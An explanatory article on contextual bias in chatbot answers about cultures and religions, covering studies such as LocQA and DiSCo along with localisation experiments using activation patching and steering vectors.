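# Contextual bias in chatbot answers about cultures and religions

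## What contextual bias means and how a chatbot uses context

Contextual bias is a systematic skew in a chatbot's answers that comes from context the chatbot lacks, assumes or misuses. It appears when the right answer depends on where a person lives, what language they speak or what faith they hold, as with emergency numbers, legal drinking ages, mourning periods and the start of holidays. People rarely say which country or religion they mean, so the chatbot has to pick one answer, list several or ask.

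*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people normally leave out the obvious in conversation. The paper studies what it calls locale-ambiguous questions, which have different correct answers in different locales but don't say which locale the speaker means. A locale is a country or region together with the language, laws and customs that apply there. Questions about religion can be ambiguous in the same way. A baker in Cairo who hears "When does today's fast end?" during Ramadan, the Muslim month of fasting, already knows the city, the date and very probably the speaker's faith, but a chatbot may have only those five words.

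### How often people ask about religion

ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week, according to OpenAI figures in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, about 45% of them concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. The largest group, 22 million a week, were about studying religious texts. Another 16 million were about understanding practices and holidays, which presumably include questions about the end of a fast. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha.

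These numbers count topics and are weak evidence of who is asking. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people may be trying to learn about other faiths, so 45% for Islam does not mean that 45% of the askers are Muslim. The five named religions add up to 86%, which leaves roughly 10 million requests a week outside them. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about modern Paganism and Witchcraft. If the counting software is poor at recognising a small religion, that religion's share will look even smaller than it is.

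Religious requests make up a modest share of all chatbot use. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, cite 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, so even if every religious request came from a different person, only about one user in thirteen would be making one. DeRose (2026), in *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, describes a "small but devoted group". But religious people may be more likely than others to consult a chatbot on moral matters. Zheng et al. found that more religious people were more open to moral advice from AI, mainly because they tend to seek moral guidance from many sources.

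### How a model learns to answer

A chatbot uses a language model to produce its answers. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The model associates the Ramadan fast with sunset because many passages about Ramadan mention sunset, not because anyone entered a rule that the fast ends then. Associations between questions and places form in the same way. If most English pages that discuss "the emergency number"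 give 911, then 911 becomes the likely continuation, whoever is asking.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may add three more questions. Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample requests with good replies, and usually also on ratings of its own replies. This stage mostly affects how the model replies, such as how long its answers are, whether it lists alternatives and whether it asks the user for a missing detail. It can also change the content of answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models leaned more towards American answers than the base models they came from.

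### What reaches the model

During a conversation, the model relies on its training and the text the product sends it. That text includes the user's latest message and usually the earlier ones. It may also include stored memory (notes the product has kept from past conversations) and instructions from the company running the service, which can include the date and an approximate location. A cue is anything in this text that hints at the user's place, culture or faith, such as the statement "I'm in Lagos", a request for halal recipes three messages earlier, the spelling "colour", or the choice to write in Arabic.

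A model has no clock, so it can interpret even a word like "today" only if the product supplies the date. Without the date, it can't determine whether a fast happening today falls in Ramadan or on Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement.

Two people can type the same words and send the model quite different amounts of context. When OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new default model in May 2026, it offered enhanced personalisation first to Plus and Pro subscribers, and only on the web, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Researchers often remove the context. Mor-Lan and colleagues sent each model only the question, with no instructions or examples. This shows how a model answers without context, but someone whose app automatically supplies their city might get a better answer than such a test would predict.

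### The default, the reading of a cue, and coverage

Contextual bias can enter at different points, and a little notation helps to separate them. Let q be a question, a an answer, and c a context, such as "a Sunni Muslim in London". The probability that a model gives answer a is then

P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c),

where the sum runs over all the contexts the question might have come from. No model need carry out this sum step by step. The formula describes what its answers amount to. P(c | q) is the weight the model in effect puts on a context, and P(a | q, c) is how likely it is to give that answer once the context is settled.

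The **default** is the context that gets the most weight when the question contains no cue. The **reading of a cue** is how far the weights move when a cue appears. They can move too little, so that the chatbot ignores a city the user named, or too far, so that it assumes a user who writes in Arabic is Muslim. **Coverage** is how much text about a culture or religion the training data holds, how varied that text is and who wrote it. Thin coverage makes P(a | q, c) less reliable, so the answer can be wrong even when the user has stated the full context.

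The way software selects answers can strengthen a model's default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts 60% of the weight on Sunni Muslims, 10% on Shia Muslims and 30% on everyone else. If the software always picks the most likely answer, users will get the Sunni one 100% of the time, even though it has only 60% of the weight. Software that samples more freely keeps some of the variety, but the same person may then get different answers on different days.

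Mor-Lan and colleagues make a related distinction between capability and propensity. Capability is whether a model can produce a fact when asked for it directly, and propensity is which fact it produces when the question leaves the choice open. A model that can produce the right fact about a country may still answer an open question with a fact about another country.

### When does today's fast end?

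The Quran (2:187) tells believers to keep the fast until night. Sunni jurists take this to mean sunset, when the sun's disc has dropped below the horizon. Most jurists of Twelver Shia Islam, the largest Shia branch, wait until the reddish glow in the eastern sky has passed overhead and faded, which takes about ten to twenty minutes longer, depending on latitude and season. Some Shia jurists accept sunset itself. About 85% of Muslims are Sunni and 10 to 15% are Shia, according to *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026).

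People who aren't Muslim also fast, and their fasts end at different times. The Yom Kippur fast ends at nightfall, by custom when three stars are visible. Hindu women who keep the Karva Chauth fast break it after moonrise. Someone on a diet with sixteen-hour fasts eats again after sixteen hours.

**With no cue**, the chatbot's answer shows its default. Suppose the date is 1 March 2026, a day in Ramadan, and the chatbot replies "5:45 pm". That is about when the sun set in New York, so the answer fits a Muslim there who follows the Sunni rule, but fails under other conditions. The reply "at sunset" depends less on place but just as much on faith. A chatbot could also ask which city and tradition the user has in mind, and for this question it probably should. But users don't want to be questioned before every answer, so some defaults are unavoidable.

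**With a city**, the question tests how well a model uses a cue. The sun set in London at about 5:40 pm that day, and a good answer to a Sunni Londoner gives that time. But this is a weak test, because a model that ignored "London" and gave New York's time would be off by only a few minutes. The same mistake would be obvious in late June, when the sun sets most of an hour later in London than in New York. "London" also doesn't indicate whether the user is Sunni or Shia. Some other cities are better evidence of this. Official timetables in Iran follow the later Shia sign, so it is sensible for a model to give a user in Tehran the later time, though that will be wrong for the city's Sunni minority.

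When a question is asked **in Arabic**, the language itself is the cue. It makes Islam a much better guess but, unlike a city, does little to narrow down the place, since more than twenty countries have Arabic as an official language. Mor-Lan and colleagues make the same point about French, which is official in 29 countries, though Arabic is not among the twelve languages they tested. An Arabic speaker may also be Shia, as most Muslims in Iraq are, or not Muslim at all. Egypt's Coptic Christians, for example, speak Arabic and keep long fasts with their own rules. The model can therefore fail by ignoring the cue and answering as if an American's question had been translated into Arabic, or by relying on it too much and treating every Arabic speaker as a Sunni.

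**With a stated affiliation**, the chatbot no longer has to guess the user's faith, so its answer shows how well it covers that tradition. "I'm Sunni" is an easy test, and a right answer proves little because the chatbot would probably use the Sunni rule by default. "I'm Shia, in London" is more informative. Most Twelver authorities would put the end of that day's fast somewhere between 5:50 and 6 pm. A user who followed a reply of 5:40 would eat too early and, on the stricter view, might have to make up the day.

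A wrong answer here still has two possible causes, which can be separated by asking the model directly what sign most Twelver jurists use. If it cannot answer, the problem is coverage. If it correctly describes the fading glow, it had the rule but failed to apply it because it misread the cue. Raza Merchant, the founder of hyder.ai, a chatbot built on Shia sources, leans towards the second explanation. Merchant told Brown that general-purpose AI had plenty of information about Islam but often lacked the religious context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Merchant has a rival product to promote and offered no test results, so this is little more than an informed complaint.

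### Prejudice, refusal and ordinary error

Contextual bias differs from hostile prejudice. Output that links Muslims with violence conveys contempt or fear, and a reader can usually recognise it. A courteous reply that gives a Shia user the Sunni time contains nothing hostile, so a filter for insults would miss it. The harm is that one group keeps getting answers meant for another. The two faults can share a source, since training text that says little about a religion may also be unkind about it. However, a developer could remove every slur from a model's output without changing its defaults.

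Contextual bias is harder for users to notice than a refusal because the biased answer is fluent and confident. Someone who reads "I can't help with religious questions" knows to check a mosque's timetable instead. The people most likely to rely on a biased answer are those who don't already know the right one. Asking which city the user is in is not a refusal, because it is a step towards answering.

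Random error is the hardest to tell apart from bias, because a single answer may not reveal which of them is at work. A model that gets a sunset time wrong may just have made an arithmetic error. The cause can be unclear even when an answer is correct. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" to a question in Indonesian may have used either country's law. Bias shows up as a pattern over many questions. Random errors make some times too early and others too late, while biased answers repeatedly fit the same place or faith. A fair test must also allow for coincidences like the drinking age, so the researchers calculated how often the American answer would also be correct locally. This was 26% for their non-English questions, while the American answer appeared in an average of 50% of replies across the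 32 models they tested.

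## Which place a chatbot assumes when none is named

Researchers suspected that chatbots assume a Western setting before they had a good way to measure it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found signs that models' ordinary answers to vague questions leaned towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic settings. In April 2026, Mor-Lan and colleagues reported a more exact result, the gap between 50% and 26%, from a test they call LocQA.

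LocQA has 44 questions on matters such as emergency numbers, the shape of stop signs and the start of the fiscal year. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 answers. "Not applicable" counts as an answer, since some countries have never had a president. The researchers aimed to include countries with at least a million native speakers of a language. Spanish therefore has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each.

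The translators had to avoid words that would reveal the country, so the only cue left in a question is its language. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which refers specifically to Israel's parliament.

### Counting American answers

Each of the 32 models answered each question once in each language. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified which of the known answers each reply offered as correct. The researchers checked 80 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

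They define global bias as

global bias = P_obs(US answer) − P_exp(US answer)

P_obs is the observed share of replies that contain the American answer. P_exp is the share expected from coincidence. For each question, it is the fraction of the language's locales where the American answer is also the local one, which is how often a model would give the American answer if it picked one of those locales at random and gave only that locale's answer. The researchers calculate P_obs − P_exp for each of the 11 non-English languages and then average the results, so Spanish, with 20 locales, has the same weight as Japanese, with one. Across all the models, the result is 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24, meaning that the American answer appeared in 24 more replies per hundred than coincidence would predict.

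Individual models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so current models may score differently.

Replies with no recognisable answer lower a model's global bias score. In 18.2% of replies, Gemini found neither a locally valid answer nor the American one, and the figure for individual models ranged from 5% to 51%. Such a reply might be a sensible "it depends where you are", a refusal or something off topic. Models that gave recognisable answers more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores using only replies that contained a recognisable answer. The ranking of the models stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.81), so differences in how often models give such answers don't account for the ranking.

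### Five kinds of American answer

Mor-Lan and colleagues sort the replies that lean on the United States into five kinds. The shares are averages across models.

| Kind | Meaning | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The American answer replaces the local one | A question in French about the date of "the constitution" gets 17 September 1787, the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
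| Intrusion | The American answer appears beside a correct local one | A question in Korean about "my" international phone code gets +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, and +81 for Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection | Several local answers are possible, and the reply has the one that matches the US | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets "911", which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain | 8.7% |
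| Framing | The US, or English, serves as the point of comparison | A question in Spanish about verb forms gets an account of Spanish verbs, then of English ones | 1.4% |
| Valid overlap | The local answer happens to equal the American one | A question in Indonesian about the drinking age gets "21" | Not stated |

The five kinds should add up to the 50% of replies that contained an American answer. The four stated shares total about 34%, so valid overlap probably accounts for the other 16% or so. On these figures, about one American answer in eight replaced the local fact, and more than a third were added to a correct reply.

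The country a model assumed can be hard to infer from its answer. Several Latin American countries use 911 as their emergency number, so a model that assumed Mexico would give the same answer as one that assumed the United States. The United States is also one of LocQA's 20 Spanish-language locales because so many Spanish speakers live there, and for them "911" is correct.

### Which country stands for a language

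A Spanish speaker in Honduras can get an answer that suits nobody in Honduras without the United States coming into it at all. The second measure, regional bias, is meant to catch this. For each locale it is a ratio:

regional bias = locale's observed share of matches ÷ locale's expected share of matches

A match is a reply that contains the locale's correct answer. A ratio of 1 means the locale gets its expected share, and a higher ratio means it gets more.

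Suppose Spanish had only three locales, Spain, Mexico and Honduras, and the test had two questions, one about the emergency number and one about the international phone code. The emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in both Mexico and Honduras. The phone codes are +34, +52 and +504. A model that picked a country at random each time would match Spain's emergency number one time in three, and the number shared by Mexico and Honduras two times in three. It would match each phone code one time in three. Over both questions, it would average 2/3 of a match for Spain and 1 each for Mexico and Honduras, so their expected shares of the matches are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%.

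Suppose the model replies "911" to one question and "+34 in Spain, +52 in Mexico" to the other. Spain has one match, Mexico two and Honduras one, so their observed shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. The ratios are 1.00 for Spain, 1.33 for Mexico and 0.67 for Honduras. Honduras's ratio is low even though 911 is correct there, because its only match is a number it shares with Mexico.

In the actual results for Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In French, France scored higher than Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Australia and New Zealand both scored below 1 in English, although they are rich and English-speaking.

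Population explains some of this. The researchers plotted each locale's average ratio against its number of speakers, and a logarithmic curve fitted much better (R² = 0.41) than a straight line (R² = 0.14). The curve has roughly the form

regional bias ≈ constant + 0.19 × log₁₀(number of speakers)

A locale's score therefore rises by about 0.19 with each tenfold increase in speakers. Big countries have an advantage, but a much smaller one than they would have if models mentioned places in proportion to their populations.

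Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", which is too strong because the curve leaves 59% of the variation unexplained. Colombia has more people than Spain or Argentina, yet it isn't among the four countries they name as over-represented in Spanish. Population may also be a proxy for a more direct cause, such as how much text a country puts online.

Bias also varied by topic. Global bias was highest, at 0.30, for questions about the state and country, a topic that includes currencies, parliaments and phone codes. It was 0.23 for language, 0.20 for holidays and the calendar, 0.07 for leisure and culture, and 0.05 for law. Regional bias was most extreme for leisure and culture, where ratios differed from 1 by an average of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for state and country.

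The researchers conclude that on cultural questions, models don't default to the United States but do favour the most populous countries. The evidence for this is thin because the leisure and culture category has only three questions. These cover the retirement age, the average number of children per family and whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup. The football question naturally leads to answers about the few countries that have won, which could account for much of the result. The law category also has only three questions. Its American answers were locally correct 54% of the time, which left less room for a large bias to show.

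### Why instruction tuning adds American answers

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared instruction-tuned open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters with their base versions. They first showed both versions three sample questions with short answers, so that the base models would keep to the format. The samples were about arithmetic, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun, so they didn't hint at any country. In every model family, the tuned version had more global bias. Regional bias was mostly lower in the tuned models, which treated countries that share a language more evenly. Larger models had more global bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning.

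The researchers' explanation is that tuning teaches models to list several answers. A base model might answer the Korean question about phone codes with only "+82", while a tuned model is more likely to say that it depends and then give the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Lists spread the matches over more countries, which pulls the regional ratios towards 1, but they also give the American answer more chances to appear.

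The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the rise in global bias than for the fall in regional bias. Tuned models did list more answers, and the growth of their lists had a correlation of 0.95 with the rise in global bias. The correlation with the fall in regional bias was only 0.47, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the rise in global bias may be an arithmetic effect of listing several answers. Suppose the 20 Spanish-language locales all had different answers to a question. A model that gave one at random would include the U.S. answer 5% of the time, and a model that listed five at random would include it 25% of the time. P_exp assumes a single answer and stays at 5%, so the second model's global bias would be 0.20 even though it didn't favor the United States. A model that listed all 20 would score 0.95.

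This can't be the full explanation, because the United States is not among the locales of the other ten non-English languages. A complete list of French-speaking countries would not include it, so a model that adds it is not just listing places where French is spoken. LocQA still can't show that models favour the United States over other outside countries, because Gemini checked only for the American answer and the answers of the language's own locales. In the Korean example, it did not check for Japan's +81.

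It is less clear why tuning would make models default to America. The tuning data may be part of the reason. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public tuning datasets for words that differ between American and British English. American forms made up 76% of the matches overall and 84% in chat data. But American forms also dominated the pretraining collections they examined, and a text with American spelling may contain nothing about emergency numbers.

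*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports a similar effect on attitudes. In six of seven model families, tuning widened the differences in how favourably models treated various countries. That makes it more plausible that tuning can strengthen national leanings in general, though liking a country is different from assuming that the user lives there. Another possibility, which Mor-Lan and colleagues mention but did not test, is that training models to share knowledge across languages makes them worse at keeping local facts separate.

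### When the question names the country

The researchers also removed the ambiguity by putting a line such as "Locale: Mexico" before each question. The American answer appeared in a larger share of the wrong replies from more accurate models. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70% of the questions right.

The figure is a share of errors, and stronger models make fewer errors, so a higher share doesn't mean that they make more American mistakes. With invented numbers, a weak model that is wrong 30% of the time and gives the American answer in a fifth of those cases makes an American error in 6% of its replies. A stronger model that is wrong 10% of the time, with two fifths of its errors American, does so in 4%.

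The counting rule was also broad enough to include American answers that a model mentioned only for comparison, so a reply with a wrong Mexican figure and an accurate remark about the United States would count as an American error. Still, these results are in some ways better evidence of a default than the answers to open questions. A user who has written "Locale: Mexico" doesn't need a list of other countries, so the habit of covering several possibilities poorly explains an American answer here.

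### Is it harmful to add the American answer to a list?

The excuse is reasonable for the open questions. The Korean reply about phone codes gives +82 first and labels every code with its country. A user in Seoul loses a second or two, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles gets the code they need. Yet this reply adds exactly as much to global bias as the French one that assumed the US Constitution. Since such additions are the largest category, 0.24 is a poor estimate of how often people receive a wrong fact. A closer estimate is the 6.5% for erasure plus some unknown part of the 8.7% for selection.

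Instead of listing answers for several countries, a model might ideally ask which country the user means, but the models tested in *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) hardly ever asked for clarification. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous for various reasons, including a missing location. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80% of the time, though they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may ask more. But if a model would otherwise silently guess one country, a labelled list is better for everyone outside that country.

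A chatbot that lists several countries' rules can still have a strong default. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about law and public administration, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. In English and with no further instructions, the four American-made models used US rules in 29% of replies. Most of their other replies compared several countries or stuck to general principles. When the researchers told the same models to give only one answer, the share using US rules rose to 70%. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, had models choose among everyday customs from 12 cultures with no context. The models chose British or American options about 35% of the time, although these represented only two of the 12 cultures.

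The American default does not hold in every language. Across all seven models in Wang and Suresh's study, 74.5% of the single answers in English used US rules, but 53.3% of those in Chinese used China's and very few used America's. This seems to conflict with LocQA, where the American answer appeared in half of non-English replies, but some of the difference comes from how the studies counted replies. Wang and Suresh labelled each reply by the main country it relied on and put comparisons in a separate category, whereas LocQA counted any list that included an American item. Chinese is also only one of LocQA's 11 non-English languages, and it has unusually plentiful data.

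It may be better to judge a reply by whether it makes clear which country it is about. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to real English-language questions from chatbot users. It counted a reply as biased if the user had given no sign of a country and the reply treated American laws, agencies or dollar amounts as universal. A reply passed if it clearly said that the information was American or told the user to check local rules. By this standard the Korean reply would pass and the French one would fail, which seems right. Without web search, the failure rate was 3 to 5% for GPT-5.4, about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These rates aren't comparable with LocQA's, because many real questions have the same answer everywhere.

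The standard is hard to apply. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of replies separately, and their agreement on US bias was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion it rose to 0.40, still the lowest of the categories they report. Some cases are clear, such as a reply that listed US federal agencies when a user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers. A less clear case is a reply that suggested Craigslist and DoorDash, among other things, to a user who wanted the easiest way to make the most money. Those suggestions are less useful in Nairobi than in the US, but reasonable people could disagree about whether to call the reply biased.

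### What users report

In these experiments, researchers did not ask users whether the default bothered them. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey about cultural mistakes more broadly, in which 63% of respondents said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once.

The 63% represents about 51 of the survey's 81 volunteers, who came from more than 22 countries. Cohere found them through social media and research communities, and half worked in technology or engineering. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to fill in a survey like this, so the 63% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for chatbot users in general. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells multilingual models. It did not require respondents to say which models they meant. The figure also includes problems other than assumed places,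 such as one German respondent's complaint about formality and grammatical gender.

One Egyptian respondent complained that when they asked in English for the average cost of a wedding, the estimates had nothing to do with prices in Egypt. Of the respondents whose main language was not English, 89.5% said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, and mostly because they expected better answers. They may well get better answers on many subjects, but switching also removes the clue to their location that their own language would have given. A question about weddings then reads the same whether it was typed in Cairo or Chicago.

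## What changes when the user names a country or culture

If a user asks for wedding prices in Egypt, the model doesn't have to assume a country. Comparing answers with and without the country named can therefore help show whether a poor answer comes from a wrong assumption about where the user lives or from a lack of knowledge.

A chatbot may give a local fact only when the user names the country, even if the question is in the local language. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. Japanese people learning English often say "green" when asked what colour a pumpkin is, though they know that American ones are orange. GPT-4o did the opposite, answering "orange" when asked in Japanese. It answered "green" when the question, still in Japanese,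 specified pumpkins in Japan.

Researchers define the explicit-implicit localisation gap as how much better a model fits its answer to a place when the prompt states the country than when the language is the only cue.

### Measuring the gap

Each question in the test has four versions, in English or a local language and with or without an opening line such as "I live in Turkey". The test has about 12,000 questions covering Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each offers two answers, one of them American. Some questions are about the user, such as "In which city do I most likely live?", with Chicago and Istanbul as the options. Others are about customs, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here".

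The gap compares two of the four versions:

gap = P(local answer | country stated, question in English) − P(local answer | no country stated, question in the local language)

The gap was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models, and it reached 68 in the worst case, Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version, and 37 points for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 20 for the large one.

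The formula changes the language and the stated country at the same time, so its result also depends on how well a model reads each language. A model with poor Bengali would show a gap even if it always treated Bengali speakers as living in Bangladesh. Differences in language ability may account for some of the 68 points.

The size of the gap also depends on the type of question. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 57 points on questions about the user's city, but only 11 on questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. Without a cue, there is no way to tell which city a user lives in. When the prompt didn't state a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of those about the user's name. Declining is sensible, but a refusal can't count as a local answer, so these refusals probably make GPT-4o's gap look larger.

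A model can score low on questions that name no country without assuming the United States. Gemma 2 9B picked the American option for 60% of the English questions that gave no country, where guessing would give 50%. In a second test with five options, one from each country, it picked the American one 22% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Both rates are closer to guessing than to a strong American default. When the prompt named the country, the model's score in the five-option test rose to between 84% and 91%.

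People may not need to name their country to get this benefit. The researchers also tried putting a single local word before the question, naming a dish, city, currency or object. For Turkey, the words were "baklava", "Istanbul", "lira" and "nazar" (a charm against the evil eye). The gap shrank greatly for every model and language.

This is good news for users whose earlier messages contain such words, but the test was easy. "Istanbul" almost names the country, and it reveals the answer when the question is whether the user lives in Chicago or Istanbul. The results also combine the four kinds of word, so they don't show whether "nazar" works as well as "lira".

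### More local stories, and more alike

Naming the country made some models' replies to open-ended requests more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 such requests, including one for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 replies to each. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. When the prompt named the country, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o it rose from 0.317 to 0.324, which is about the size of the margin of error.

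Some of this increase is hard to avoid, because thirty stories set in Turkey will have more in common than thirty stories that could be set anywhere, even if every one is original and well observed.

The researchers also had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts and pick the one that relied more on cultural stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B scored about 0.01 or less when no country was named, and from 0.13 in Bengali to 0.40 in English when one was. The near-zero scores are unsurprising, since a kite story with nothing Turkish in it can hardly stereotype Turkey. GPT-4o also rated the texts with a named country as more faithful to the culture, with scores of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for those without. Naming the country seems to have added both stereotypes and faithful cultural content. No readers from the countries concerned judged the stories, which is a serious omission for a question about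 stereotypes.

### Where localisation happens inside the model

If a model has the local fact but doesn't use it, naming the country should make the difference at some point in its processing. Veselovsky and colleagues looked for that point in Gemma 2 9B with a technique called activation patching.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers for every token, known as the token's activations, and the layer adds an adjustment to them. After the last layer, the numbers for the final token determine what the model will write next. Activation patching copies these numbers from one run of the model into another:

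1. Run the model on a question in Russian about which name is common "here", with the options labelled A (George) and B (Sergey). Save the final token's activations after one layer.
2. Run the model on the same question in English, with the options labelled 1 (George) and 2 (Sergey). Left alone, it answers "1".
3. Repeat the English run, but at the same layer replace the final token's activations with the saved Russian ones. Let the model finish.
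4. Record the answer, then do the same for the other layers.

The label the model picks shows what the copied numbers contained. If the model now answers "B", they contained the finished answer from the Russian run. If it answers "2", they contained something more like "the setting is Russia", which the model then applied to the English question using that question's labels.

When the researchers swapped the numbers in an early layer, the model still tended to answer "1", because later layers could take in the English question again. After a swap in a late layer, it answered "B". Swaps in the layers between made "2" a much more likely answer, and its probability rose at around layer 23 and dropped at around layer 30. So for a few layers the model appears to represent the setting separately from the answer.

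The researchers then repeated the test with two prompts in the local language that differed only in whether they named the country. The same layers mattered, and the effect was stronger. Naming the country and writing in its language therefore seem to work through the same part of the model, but the language has a weaker effect. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and one fairly small model, Gemma 2 9B. It describes that model reasonably well, but it is only a hypothesis about others.

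### Steering without naming the country

If the setting has its own representation, it should be possible to add it directly. Veselovsky and colleagues did this with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction. They took many questions with a line such as "I live in Turkey", and the same questions without it, and calculated

v = average activations with the country − average activations without it

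Everything the two sets have in common cancels out, and what is left is roughly the effect of mentioning Turkey. They then added v to the activations at one layer while the model was answering a question that didn't mention the country:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets how strongly the vectors push the model towards local answers, and a negative value pushes it towards American answers. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer with vectors made from prompts in the local languages.

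| Questions about | No country stated | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| The user's name | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench topics | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering closed about two thirds of the gap for cities but only about a sixth for CulturalBench. It helped most with guessing who the user was and much less with questions about how people live. The researchers chose the layers and strengths that worked best, so even these results may be somewhat inflated.

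A vector made only from questions about names also improved answers about cities and customs, so it must have captured more than a list of Turkish names. The researchers also averaged the vectors for the other countries and applied the result to a country they had left out. This "universal" vector helped too. It worked with five options as well as two, which suggests it did more than rule out the American answer, since that would still leave four to choose from. In Turkish, for example, it raised the share of local answers from 29% to 44%, while stating the country raised it to 84%.

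Steering preserved more of the variety in stories than stating the country did. GPT-4o also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped in four of the five languages, but more stereotyped in French.

In some sample replies, steering vectors led the model to a dance from roughly the right region but the wrong country. Asked in English for a traditional dance, the model with the Turkey vector answered with the dabke, which it described as a dance from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladesh vector, it answered with Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Ordinary users can't apply steering vectors, because doing so requires access to the model's internals.

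### Twelve cultures and four amounts of context

Each question in Veselovsky and colleagues' main test offers an American answer and one other. DiSCo, the study in which Arora and colleagues found that models favour British and American customs, adds context in stages. Its 304 questions about food, family and leisure each have four options, drawn from four of 12 cultures, and every option is a valid answer somewhere. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options, shown to the model without the place names, are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom).

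The researchers asked each question with four amounts of context:

- no context
- the user's location, such as "The user is located in West Java"
- the location and an instruction that the user wants "a locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice"
- one fact about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java, but no location for the user

Each culture's score for the default is the number of times a model chose its options divided by the number of times those options appeared, scaled so that the scores for the 12 cultures add up to 1. An equal share would be 0.083. Averaged over six models, the United Kingdom scored 0.182 and the United States 0.170, followed by China and South Korea at just under 0.10 each. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria were last at 0.030 each.

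Adding the location helped every model. They chose the option from the user's culture 43 to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the added instruction, the range was 50 to 66%.

Arora and colleagues claim that this help widens the gap between cultures. They compare four well-covered cultures (the United Kingdom, the United States, China and South Korea) with three poorly covered ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). For DeepSeek V3.2, the average difference between the two groups was 0.122 with no context and 0.176 with the location and instruction. The difference grew in all six models. They conclude that a chatbot which personalises its answers through prompts will become relatively more biased towards cultures that already do well.

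### Does a location really widen the gap?

Probably not, because the two numbers seem to be in different units. The 0.122 is a difference between shares that add up to 1 across 12 cultures. The 0.176 appears to be a difference between success rates, meaning how often the model picked a culture's option when the user was from that culture. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but success rates fit its other results much better than shares do.

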